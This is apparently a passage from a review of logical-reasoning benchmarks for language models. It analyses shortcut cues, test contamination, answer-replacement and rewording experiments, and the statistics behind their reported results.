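These studies mainly used questions about science, general knowledge and common sense. In ReClor, guessing the missing question would help less, because it is often a stock phrase such as "which one of the following, if true, most strengthens the argument?" and the premises are in the passage. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose by 2.6 points when Yu and colleagues added the question to the options, and by another 9.8 points when they also added the passage.

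### Questions on which common sense is useless

In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that ReClor and LogiQA mix logic with common sense, so a model may recognise a plausible option without deriving it. To prevent this, they built a dataset of 12,589 four-option questions. A program generates formulas such as "if A or B, then C", and a logic solver works out what follows from them. Unrelated sentences from two public inference datasets then replace the letters. One question includes the premise that if a large crowd waits in line at a bus terminal or Beck's first contribution will appear on Monday evening, then James and Ella killed a woman. GPT-4 got this question wrong because it treated the crowd as a fact rather than a condition.

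On the 900 test questions, GPT-4 scored 32.2% and GPT-4o scored 34.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scored 51.3% on a subset of 40 questions, with a standard error of up to eight points. Four graduate students who had passed a qualifying test in logic averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The prompt asked the models to answer without an explanation, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o, unlike o1-preview, could not write out their reasoning before answering.

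The strange sentences were only part of the difficulty. When Chung and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of problem in symbols, its score rose seven points (about three standard errors) to 39.1%, which is still low.

They also asked GPT-3.5 to answer as well as it could without using logical reasoning. If a dataset depends on logic, this instruction should lower the score. The standard errors below use the test-set sizes that Chung and colleagues list and treat the two runs as separate samples.

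| Dataset | Questions | Normal prompt (%) | Told not to reason logically (%) | Change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 1,000 | 57.3 | 59.8 | +2.5 | 2.2 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1,470 | 51.9 | 53.2 | +1.3 | 1.8 |
| DivLogicEval | 900 | 32.2 | 28.6 | −3.6 | 2.2 |

Chung and colleagues concluded that DivLogicEval depends more on logical reasoning than the other two datasets. But all three changes are smaller than two standard errors, so each could be chance. The difference between the changes on ReClor and DivLogicEval is slightly stronger evidence, at 6.1 points, or about two standard errors. However, the paper's detailed results give a different baseline for GPT-3.5 on DivLogicEval, 29.6% with the normal prompt. If that baseline is right, the drop on DivLogicEval shrinks to one point and the difference between the datasets to 3.5 points, little more than one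 standard error. Repeated runs vary by similar amounts. An older Gemini model scored between 30.0% and 32.4% in five runs on DivLogicEval.

It is also doubtful that a prompt can switch reasoning off. If GPT-3.5 gave only a letter in both conditions, any reasoning happened inside the network, and nobody checked whether the instruction changed it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have reduced the model's use of logic without eliminating it. Even written reasoning can be hard to suppress. Balepur and colleagues tried to stop DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version from thinking by adding a statement that the thinking was finished, but both still wrote extensive reasoning. GPT-3.5's score on DivLogicEval also had little room to fall, because it started only about seven points above guessing.

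A separate comparison concerned vocabulary. Chung and colleagues measured how far the word frequencies in each test set differ from those in a sample of Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *P*(*w*) and *Q*(*w*) are the shares of word *w* in two texts, the divergence is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) × log( *P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*) ),

summed over all words. It is zero if every word is equally frequent in both texts. With natural logarithms, a word that makes up 1% of the first text and 0.01% of the second adds 0.01 × ln 100, or about 0.05.

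| Test set | Different words | KL divergence from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 13,546 | 1.32 |
| ReClor | 7,785 | 1.44 |
| DivLogicEval | 6,748 | 1.87 |
| FOLIO | 1,140 | 2.77 |
| RuleTaker | 67 | 4.29 |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 108 | 6.24 |
| RobustLR | 47 | 6.28 |

Datasets generated from templates are much further from ordinary English than exam questions are, but this distance does not predict scores well. DivLogicEval is fairly close to Wikipedia, yet GPT-4 got only 32% on it, while four of the five current models that Canoğlu and Qara tested got 100% on PrOntoQA, the dataset that PrOntoQA-OOD extends. The measure is also based on word frequencies, which do not reflect how sentences fit together, so it misses the feature that makes DivLogicEval unusual.

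### Cues that follow from logic itself

Careful editing can remove hints such as overlong right options. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that other cues would remain because they follow from the nature of logical problems. They studied a set of artificial problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has:

- between 5 and 30 adjectives, which serve as labels without any meaning;
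- at least one fact, such as "Alice is calm";
- up to four times as many rules as adjectives, each with one to three conditions and one conclusion;
- a query, such as whether Alice is kind, which is true if the facts and rules prove it and false otherwise.

The depth of a true query is the number of steps in its shortest proof, counted along the longest branch. Depths in SimpleLogic range from zero to six.

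Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. Rule-first sampling draws the facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. Suppose the adjectives are calm, kind, loud, proud and tired, and the program draws these facts and rules:

- Alice is calm. Alice is loud.
- If loud, then tired.
- If calm and tired, then proud.
- If calm and proud, then kind.

If the query is "kind", the program derives "tired" from "loud", "proud" from "calm" and "tired", and "kind" from "calm" and "proud". The answer is true, with a depth of three.

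Label-first sampling begins with the answers. The program might decide that calm, loud and tired are true and that kind and proud are false. It then draws facts and rules that fit:

- Alice is calm. Alice is loud.
- If loud, then tired.
- If calm and proud, then kind.
- If kind, then loud.

It has to reject "if calm and tired, then proud", because that rule would prove "proud", which it has already declared false. The query "kind" is now false, since nothing proves that Alice is proud.

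Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but the two produce a given problem with different frequencies. The wording, format and rules of logic are identical, so only P(*x*) changes, which makes this a pure covariate shift. BERT is also large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer carries out one step of inference, and this version solved every problem with a depth of up to ten.

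They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on hundreds of thousands of problems. The table gives their accuracy by depth.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 (%) | Depth 2 (%) | Depth 4 (%) | Depth 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
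| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

After training on rule-first problems, BERT got 95.5% of new rule-first problems right at depth six, but only 57.3% of label-first ones. Training on both kinds did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first method slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth six fell to 55.2%.

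They concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. The results at small depths suggest a narrower conclusion for the copy trained on rule-first problems, which got over 99% right on both kinds of problem up to depth two. It may have learned a sound method for short proofs and relied on cues for longer ones. The copy trained on label-first problems fell to 53% at depth two, so its results don't support the same conclusion.

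### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can make an unprovable statement provable, but never the reverse. In the label-first example above, the extra rule "if loud, then proud" would change the answer from false to true, and no extra rule could stop Alice from being tired. So the query is more likely to be true in problems with more rules. The query was true in 49.9% of the rule-first problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model can do well on such data by answering "true" whenever there are many rules.

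The number of facts has the same effect. The average length of the rules has the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to apply than a rule with one. The strength of these relationships depends on the sampling method, so a model that has learned them from problems sampled one way will misjudge problems sampled the other way.

To check whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue, Zhang and colleagues created a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which half of the queries were true for every number of rules up to 80. At depth six, the copy of BERT trained on ordinary rule-first problems scored 95.5% on those problems but 88.3% on the balanced ones. A copy trained on balanced problems scored 68.1% on label-first problems, almost 11 points more than the ordinary copy, but most of the gap between rule-first and label-first scores remained.

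Removing all the cues at once is impractical. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some feature have true queries, where *p* is more than half. To make half of them false without reducing their number, we need

*k* = 0.5 / (1 − *p*)

times as many problems to choose from. As features are combined, *p* approaches one and *k* grows rapidly:

| Feature of the problem | True queries (%) | Problems needed |
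|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8 | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, average statement length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5 | 20 times as many |
| 15 facts, the same average length, 58 rules | 99.1 | 55.6 times as many |

These figures are for a single combination of values, and a balanced dataset would need the same for every combination. Balancing only the number of rules, up to 80, took 5.6 million problems and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Even unlimited computing could not balance every feature at once. The complete list of a problem's features is the problem itself, which has only one correct answer, so no problem can have the same features and the opposite answer.

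Dataset designers can weaken the cues they know about. *RobustLR* (2022) introduced a logic dataset whose negated statements made it possible to control the shares of true and false answers within each set of facts and rules.

The SimpleLogic results show that scores can differ by almost 40 points between two datasets with the same logic, wording and format. They are weaker evidence about zero-shot scores, because BERT was trained on a huge number of problems generated by one method, and a general-purpose model may never have had such narrow training.

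### Training a model to write one step at a time

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and found the same failure. They then trained two models based on BART, a language model of similar size to BERT that can write text. One model wrote a whole proof followed by "true" or "false". The other wrote only the next rule to apply. A separate program checked that the rule could be applied, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated problem to the model. This repeated until the model wrote "true" or "false".

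| Model, trained on rule-first problems | Rule-first, depth 6 (%) | Label-first, depth 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| BART, whole proof | 78.1 | 63.4 |
| BART, one step at a time with a checker | 99.97 | 100.0 |

The step-by-step system scored at least 99.8% overall on every combination of training and test data. A plausible reason is that the number of rules no longer helps, because having more rules makes a "true" answer more likely but doesn't identify which rule to apply next.

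Writing a proof did not by itself stop the model from relying on cues. After training on label-first problems, the whole-proof model scored 76.5% on rule-first problems at depth six. Answering "false" every time would have scored 76%, because only about 24% of those queries were true. The model correctly labelled just 3% of the true queries. It had apparently learned another cue, that queries requiring long chains of inference are usually false.

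The comparison does not isolate the effect of writing single steps. The step-by-step model had more training examples than the whole-proof model, because each proof step counted as a separate example. The checker also kept track of what the step-by-step model had already proved. Reasoning models write out steps too, but usually without such a checker, and their chains of thought have their own weaknesses on problems unlike those in training.

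Enström and colleagues also checked the individual steps and found errors in fewer than 1% of the proofs, most often a rule that was not in the problem. In one case the model wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless". The two words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, which BART had learned before its training on logic, but in SimpleLogic they are unrelated labels.

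## Test questions the model may have seen before

Even a question without such cues can be easy for a model that was trained on it. Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. ReClor, LogiQA and AR-LSAT are public, so any large collection of web text used for training may contain their questions.

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share *c* of the test questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score is then

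*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

If memorization alone explained why GPT-4 scored higher on LogiQA 2.0 (72.3%) than on newer questions from the same exam (58.5%), it would have to have memorized about a third of LogiQA 2.0's test answers. Memorizing the same share of answers raises a weak model's score more than a strong model's. Memorizing a third would raise a score from 20% to 47%, but only from 90% to 93%.

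### Copies, paraphrases and similar questions

An exact copy of a test question helps a model only if the model remembers the answer that goes with it. Developers can find exact copies by searching for matching text, but this search misses reworded ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data may remain after developers remove the original questions, and may still point to the right answers.

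*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, contain many reworded duplicates of test questions, even though its developers had tried hard to filter duplicates out. In controlled experiments, training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a dataset of reasoning problems set in short stories, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control dataset stayed the same. Training on a realistic number of duplicates also raised accuracy on other questions from the same dataset, so exposure to part of a dataset can raise the score on the rest without improving reasoning in general. On programming tests, however, training on duplicates from one dataset also helped with another.

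Past exam questions that only resemble the test questions don't give a model the test answers to memorise, and human candidates practise on them too. They may teach a general method, or only habits that suit one exam. An exam's old and new papers usually share a format, so training on similar questions should help with both, while training on copies or paraphrases of the test questions should help mainly with the old papers.

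When a company doesn't disclose a model's training data, researchers can't search it for test questions. Instead, they usually check when a dataset came out, search the web for its questions, or prompt the model in ways that might reveal whether it remembers them (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, *None of the Others*, 2025). None of these methods is conclusive, because companies keep updating their models and questions can leak indirectly.

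### Old and new exam questions

If a model saw the old questions in training and the exam board wrote the new ones later, the new ones should be harder for that model, but not for a model that had seen neither. To test this, we can compare model A, which may have seen the old questions, with model B, which cannot have:

(A's score on old − A's score on new) − (B's score on old − B's score on new).

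The subtraction removes the effect of anything that made the new questions harder by the same amount for both models. RoBERTa can serve as model B for LogiQA because it was released in 2019, before the dataset existed. GPT-4's score dropped no more than RoBERTa's on the newer civil service questions, so the comparison gives no sign that GPT-4 benefited from seeing the old ones. RoBERTa is an imperfect control, though, because fine-tuning on LogiQA may have taught it cues that were missing from the newer exams. That would have made its drop unusually large and could hide an effect of contamination on GPT-4.

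An exam board may also choose new topics, write harder questions or change the mix of question types from one year to the next, and researchers may select or translate the questions differently. Human scores are a partial check, since they show whether the new questions are harder for people. But a different mix of question types can lower a model's score even if it hardly affects human scores.

A new dataset can also contain old questions. LogiQA 2.0, an enlarged edition of LogiQA, came out in 2023, but its exam questions are older. In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) considered it a reliable measure of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's reasoning. They argued that the models may have seen ReClor and LogiQA in training but not LogiQA 2.0, because of its release date. Their results don't fit this argument either. If GPT-4 had benefited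 from seeing LogiQA in training, it should have scored higher on LogiQA than on LogiQA 2.0, but it scored 43.2% on LogiQA and 52.3% on LogiQA 2.0, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

The newer exam questions may not be new to later models. QwQ-32B scored about the same on them as on LogiQA 2.0, but its developers trained it well after Liu and colleagues had collected the questions in 2023. It may reason well enough to handle both sets, or the newer questions may have entered its training data. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing it on questions from an exam held after its training.

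### Shuffling the options and replacing the answer

Researchers can also alter known questions so that a remembered answer no longer helps. Bao and colleagues made three altered versions each of ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. In one, they shuffled the options, so remembering that the answer was B is useless. In another, they replaced the correct option with "none of the other options is correct". The third combines both changes. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy they reported.

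| Dataset and model | Original (%) | Shuffled (%) | Answer replaced (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor, GPT-3.5 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| ReClor, GPT-4 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| LogiQA, GPT-3.5 | 37.6 | 39.5 | 24.5 | 25.8 |
| LogiQA, GPT-4 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| LogiQA 2.0, GPT-3.5 | 50.9 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| LogiQA 2.0, GPT-4 | 52.3 | 26.2 | 17.3 | 16.9 |

Bao and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen the datasets in training without learning to reason in general. The effect of shuffling the answer options does not support this. If GPT-4 had remembered the positions of answers, its score should have fallen on the older datasets. On ReClor it fell by 3.3 points, about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two runs as separate samples, and on LogiQA it rose by almost ten points. The large drop came on LogiQA 2.0, which Bao and colleagues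 believed the models had not seen.

The prompts also differed. In the first version of their paper, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Logical Reasoning Tasks* (2023), Bao and colleagues explain that their instruction for the shuffled questions included an example, so this test was not strictly zero-shot. For the replaced answers, they told the models they could choose the new option.

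Some of the figures are also doubtful. With both changes, GPT-3.5's result is 25.83% on both LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0, and GPT-4's is 16.86% on both. Such matches are unlikely for sets of 651 and 1,569 questions. The latest version of the paper, from January 2025, keeps these figures but gives 22.86% and 16.26% for LogiQA in a separate comparison. ReClor's validation set has 500 questions, so every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.2%. None of the unrounded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores on ReClor is, perhaps because Bao and colleagues left some replies out of the count.

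Sánchez Salido and colleagues used the same kind of replacement on two sets of knowledge questions, both available in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, which is public. The other consisted of unpublished university entrance questions, which models are much less likely to have seen. The table shows the English results for six of the 16 models.

| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, replaced (%) | Private, original (%) | Private, replaced (%) |
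|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32 | 3 | 40 | 3 |

The paper expresses each drop as a percentage of the original score. The smallest is 10%, for DeepSeek-R1-70B on the private questions (from 60% to 54%), and the largest is 92.5%, for Leniachat-Gemma-2B (from 40% to 3%). DeepSeek-R1-70B's drop is small partly because its original score was low. It got 77% on the same private questions in Spanish, and replacing the answer lowered that score by 16%. Still, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost less than most other models.

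The average drop was 56.9% on MMLU in its original English and 49.8% on the private questions in their original Spanish. Sánchez Salido and colleagues took the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination. It could be, but the two sets also differ in subject matter and level. On both sets, the average drop was larger in translation, at 58.4% on MMLU in Spanish and 50.2% on the private questions in English. The researchers state the opposite, that drops were larger in the original language, which would make sense if models had seen the originals.

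### Why scores fall below the guessing level

A model that could no longer use its memory would have to guess, and with four options it would score about 25%. When "none of the others" replaced the correct answer, GPT-4 scored only 14.5% on ReClor and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on MMLU. To score this low, a model has to avoid the new option. One likely reason, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge, is that models have learned that "none of the others" is common in multiple-choice tests but seldom correct. A model can learn this from tests in general, without having seen the particular question.

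Students also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an earlier study cited in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), their average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%, a relative drop of 32%, close to GPT-4o's 31% on MMLU. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models and found drops of 30 to 50%. When "none of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, the models scored about as well as usual.

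After Llama 3 8B was trained on questions with a "none of the above" option, its accuracy when that option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% before and 63.6% after). The model therefore already contained enough information to answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong. Part of the gain came from choosing "none of the above" more often, since accuracy on questions where that option was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

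The wording of a "none of the above" option also affects scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports a test of GPT-3.5 on 300 five-option arithmetic problems in which the last option was always correct. The model scored 16.7% when that option read "something else" and 32.3% when it read "none of the above".

Replacing the answer can also change the task. One ReClor question states that people without keyboarding skills cannot use a computer, and that people who cannot use a computer cannot write essays with a word processor. The correct option is that anyone who can write essays this way has at least some keyboarding skills. None of the other three options follows from the passage, so "none of the other options is correct" is a fair replacement. But many ReClor questions ask which option *most* weakens or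 strengthens an argument, and without the best option, the second best may be a defensible answer. Tam and colleagues give a similar example from biology, where removing "a fetus" makes "an embryo" the most suitable option. They excluded such questions, but Bao and colleagues don't mention doing so.

Another result makes it doubtful that GPT-4's low scores came from a lack of reasoning. Bao and colleagues used a program to restate options and passages in logically equivalent forms, then added the restatements to the prompt. On the ReClor questions with both changes, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 87.7%, about its accuracy on the original questions. The restatements may have helped GPT-4 reason, but they may also have given away the answer, because the program could restate only some options and "none of the other options is correct" might have stood out for lacking a restatement.

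### Replacing names and numbers

A better test changes the content of a question but keeps the form of the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. The prompt always includes the text, so the model never needs outside knowledge.

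They tested nine models. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the names and numbers, every model scored significantly lower on the fictitious versions, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The largest drop on any kind of question was 15.7 points, for a small Olmo 3 model on questions that require an inference other than arithmetic or dates. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, scoring 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. The gap is only 3.4 points, but its errors were 1.8 times as frequent on the fictitious articles.

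The models seldom made these errors by recalling the real facts. Among wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model, matched the answer for the real article. Familiarity must help in some other way, perhaps by making the text easier to process. Results on questions that only require finding a stated fact are consistent with this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so its losses need not come from reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 and 7.8 points, respectively, which suggests a greater effect on reasoning.

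When GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, its accuracy rose on both the real and the fictitious articles, but the gap between them did not close. It was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 points at medium and high effort, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

MemoReason measures familiarity with a subject, which is broader than contamination with test questions. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in actual test questions, which were arithmetic word problems, then kept the solution steps and recalculated the answers. On GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, the accuracy of three recent open models fell by 12 to 26 points. On two datasets with shorter and more regular problems, their accuracy mostly stayed near or above 98%.

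The drops on GSM8K probably overstate the effect of changing the numbers. Barker and colleagues altered only problems that a model had first answered correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky. Accuracy on such problems can fall in a second test even if the problems stay the same. The difference between datasets still shows that a model can handle new numbers in one dataset but lose accuracy in another.

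### A logic puzzle before and after one change

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, controlled the exposure themselves. They trained models on logic puzzles and then tested them on slightly altered versions. The puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one of them:

- Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave."
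- Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight."

Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two are of different kinds, so Jacob's statement is false, but knights cannot lie. If Jacob is a knave, the two are of the same kind, so his statement is true, but knaves cannot tell the truth. Oliver must therefore be a knight, so his statement is true and Jacob is a knave.

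Changing one word gives a new puzzle in which Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knight." Jacob's statement is unchanged and still proves that Oliver is a knight, but Oliver's statement now makes Jacob a knight too. A model that repeats the memorized answer to the first puzzle will get Jacob wrong, while one that works through the statements will do no worse than before. The new puzzle has the same format, about the same difficulty, and no unusual option to avoid.

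Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score:

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those after the change, the score is (90 − 40) / 100, or 50%. A model with no memory of the puzzles can also have a score above zero, because it will sometimes solve the original version and fail on the changed one. If it solves each version independently with probability *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

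Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of islanders. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight islanders, which is too high to be explained by inconsistent reasoning alone. The scores were generally lower on unseen puzzles. Changing a statement reduced accuracy more than changing names or reordering the statements, so the models had not just stored the exact text.

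When Xie and colleagues made knights the liars and knaves the truth-tellers, the models got almost nothing right. This change had a much stronger effect than the others, probably because the models associated knights with honesty and ignored the new definition. As with "none of the above", a failure on an altered question can come from a general habit instead of a memory of the original.

As training continued, the models memorised a larger share of the puzzles but also became more accurate on unseen ones. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini on 10,000 puzzles with eight islanders, giving it only the answers. It then solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, compared with almost none before. Guessing would solve one in 256. Without this fine-tuning, the reasoning model o1 solved 86% of the eight-islander puzzles, while the best of the other models that Xie and colleagues tested solved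 11%.

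## The same logic in different words

GPT-4 scored 43 points higher on MED than on HELP, although both datasets test monotonicity. The gap could have many causes, because two datasets usually differ in wording, subject matter, mix of question types, difficulty and answer keys all at once. Most of these differences disappear in a matched pair, which is two versions of one problem with the same logic and answer but different wording or layout. If a model solves one version and fails the other, the cause may be the wording or layout, or it may be chance, since many models don't give the same answer every time. It can't be the mix of questions or the depth of the logic, because both versions require the same inferences.

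### Three outcomes for each pair

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sort the results for pairs of yes-or-no questions into three groups. A model gets both versions right in a share *R* of the pairs, both wrong in a share *D*, and exactly one right in a share *U*. Then

*R* + *D* + *U* = 1,

average accuracy = *R* + *U*/2,

share of pairs with the same answer = *R* + *D*.

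Accuracy alone does not determine *R*. Suppose two models both score 70% on each wording. The first might get both versions right in 70% of the pairs and both wrong in 30%, so the wording never matters. The second might get both right in only 40% and exactly one right in the other 60%, so its answer changes with the wording in most pairs.

GPT-5 mini came closer to the second case. On Jiang and Zhai's problems, it scored 70.0% with the original wording and 72.0% with the alternative. It got both versions right in 54.6% of the pairs, both wrong in 12.6%, and exactly one right in 32.9%. The two scores were close because the 278 problems it solved only in the original wording nearly offset the 314 it solved only in the alternative.

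The same cancellation can mislead a statistical test. In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave 24 older models 108 simple questions about geometric figures, such as whether every green figure must be a triangle if every triangle is green. They also wrote three variants, which added facts about the number of sides, replaced "triangle" with the invented word "marmal", or reversed the question. Because equal accuracy does not imply equal answers, they compared the answers with McNemar's test. They found few significant differences and concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly stable.

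But McNemar's test only checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. For GPT-5 mini's results it gives

(|278 − 314| − 1)² / (278 + 314) ≈ 2.1,

which is not significant (*p* ≈ 0.15), even though a third of the pairs had one right and one wrong answer. The test can detect that one wording is harder than another, but it cannot show that a model's answers are stable.

### Who stands in front of whom

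Jiang and Zhai's main problems describe people standing in a line. With four people, the two versions might be:

- Bob is in front of Cal. Amy is in front of Bob. Cal is in front of Dan.
- Cal is in front of Dan. Bob is behind Amy. Cal is behind Bob.

Both versions ask whether Amy is in front of Dan, and the answer is yes. The original version always uses "in front of". The reworded version restates some of the statements using "behind" and reshuffles the statements and the list of names. Jiang and Zhai generated 200 pairs at each of nine lengths, from 4 to 1,024 people, with the answer "yes" for half and "no" for the other half. They then replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in the same problems. Six models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

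The sample prompt printed in the paper contains a mistake. It puts Mark behind Donna when Donna should be behind Mark, so the question has no answer. Such mistakes cannot be common in the data, because GPT-4.1 correctly answered all 200 reworded questions about 16 people.

The table gives accuracy over all nine lengths.

| Model | Front/behind, original (%) | Front/behind, reworded (%) | Front/behind, both right (%) | Left/right, original (%) | Left/right, reworded (%) |
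|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 86.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 64.2 | 66.1 |

Replacing "front/behind" with "left/right" lowered GPT-4.1's score on the original versions by 22 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 5. GPT-4.1 led by 12 points with "front/behind" and trailed by 15 with "left/right". A dataset that used only one of these word pairs would give a misleading ranking of the two models.

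GPT-4.1 scored low largely because it answered "yes" too often. It did so for 78% of the original left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Given its overall accuracy of 70.9%, it must have got about 99% of the questions right when the answer was "yes" and about 43% when it was "no". It scored 13 points higher on the reworded left/right versions.

Longer lines made the models less consistent between wordings. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 solved 77.5% of the original front/behind versions and 68.5% of the reworded ones, but it solved both versions in 56.8% of the pairs. If its results on the two versions were independent, it would have solved both in 53% of the pairs, so solving one version was only weak evidence that it could solve the other.

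Jiang and Zhai caution that these failures do not show that models can't follow long chains of inference. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and each appears in only one statement. If a person at one end is in front of anyone, they are in front of everyone, so a single statement is enough to answer the question. Lengthening the line therefore tests how well a model handles a long text, and its errors may come from failing to find the right statement.

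Most of the accuracy lost to rewording came from reversing the statements. Reversing every statement while keeping them in the same order lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9 points and GPT-5's by 12, while changing only the order altered each model's accuracy by less than a point. This also shows a limit of matched pairs, which is that equal logic does not guarantee equal difficulty. "Bob is behind Amy" has the same content as "Amy is in front of Bob", but a reader may have to turn it around before answering a question about who is in front.

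Part of the instability occurs even when the wording stays the same. When Jiang and Zhai sent each original prompt twice, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% between the original and reworded versions. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 75.1% and 67.1%, so most of its changed answers would probably have occurred without any rewording. Across the six models, agreement was 6 to 11 percentage points lower between the original and reworded versions than between identical prompts. This difference is a better estimate of the effect of wording than *U*.

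A second set of problems, with 4 to 128 rules each, resembles RuleTaker more closely. One version of each rule puts the conditions first ("If a and b, then c"), while the other puts the conclusion first and introduces the conditions with "whenever". Each of the eight models had average accuracies within two points of each other on the two wordings, yet the models got exactly one version right in 18% to 32% of the pairs. Jiang and Zhai did not repeat identical prompts here. With 32 rules, all eight models scored within four points of chance on the original wording, so many of the changed answers may be different guesses.

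### More reasoning and longer lines

All of these models answered immediately. Jiang and Zhai also tested front/behind problems on GPT-5.4, a newer model whose users can choose how much it reasons before answering.

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original (%) | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded (%) | 2,048 people, original (%) | 2,048 people, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
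| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, even low effort removed most of the errors, and at high effort the model gave the same answer to both versions in 99.4% of pairs. With 2,048 people, the model at high effort still scored 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the reworded versions. No answer was cut off for length.

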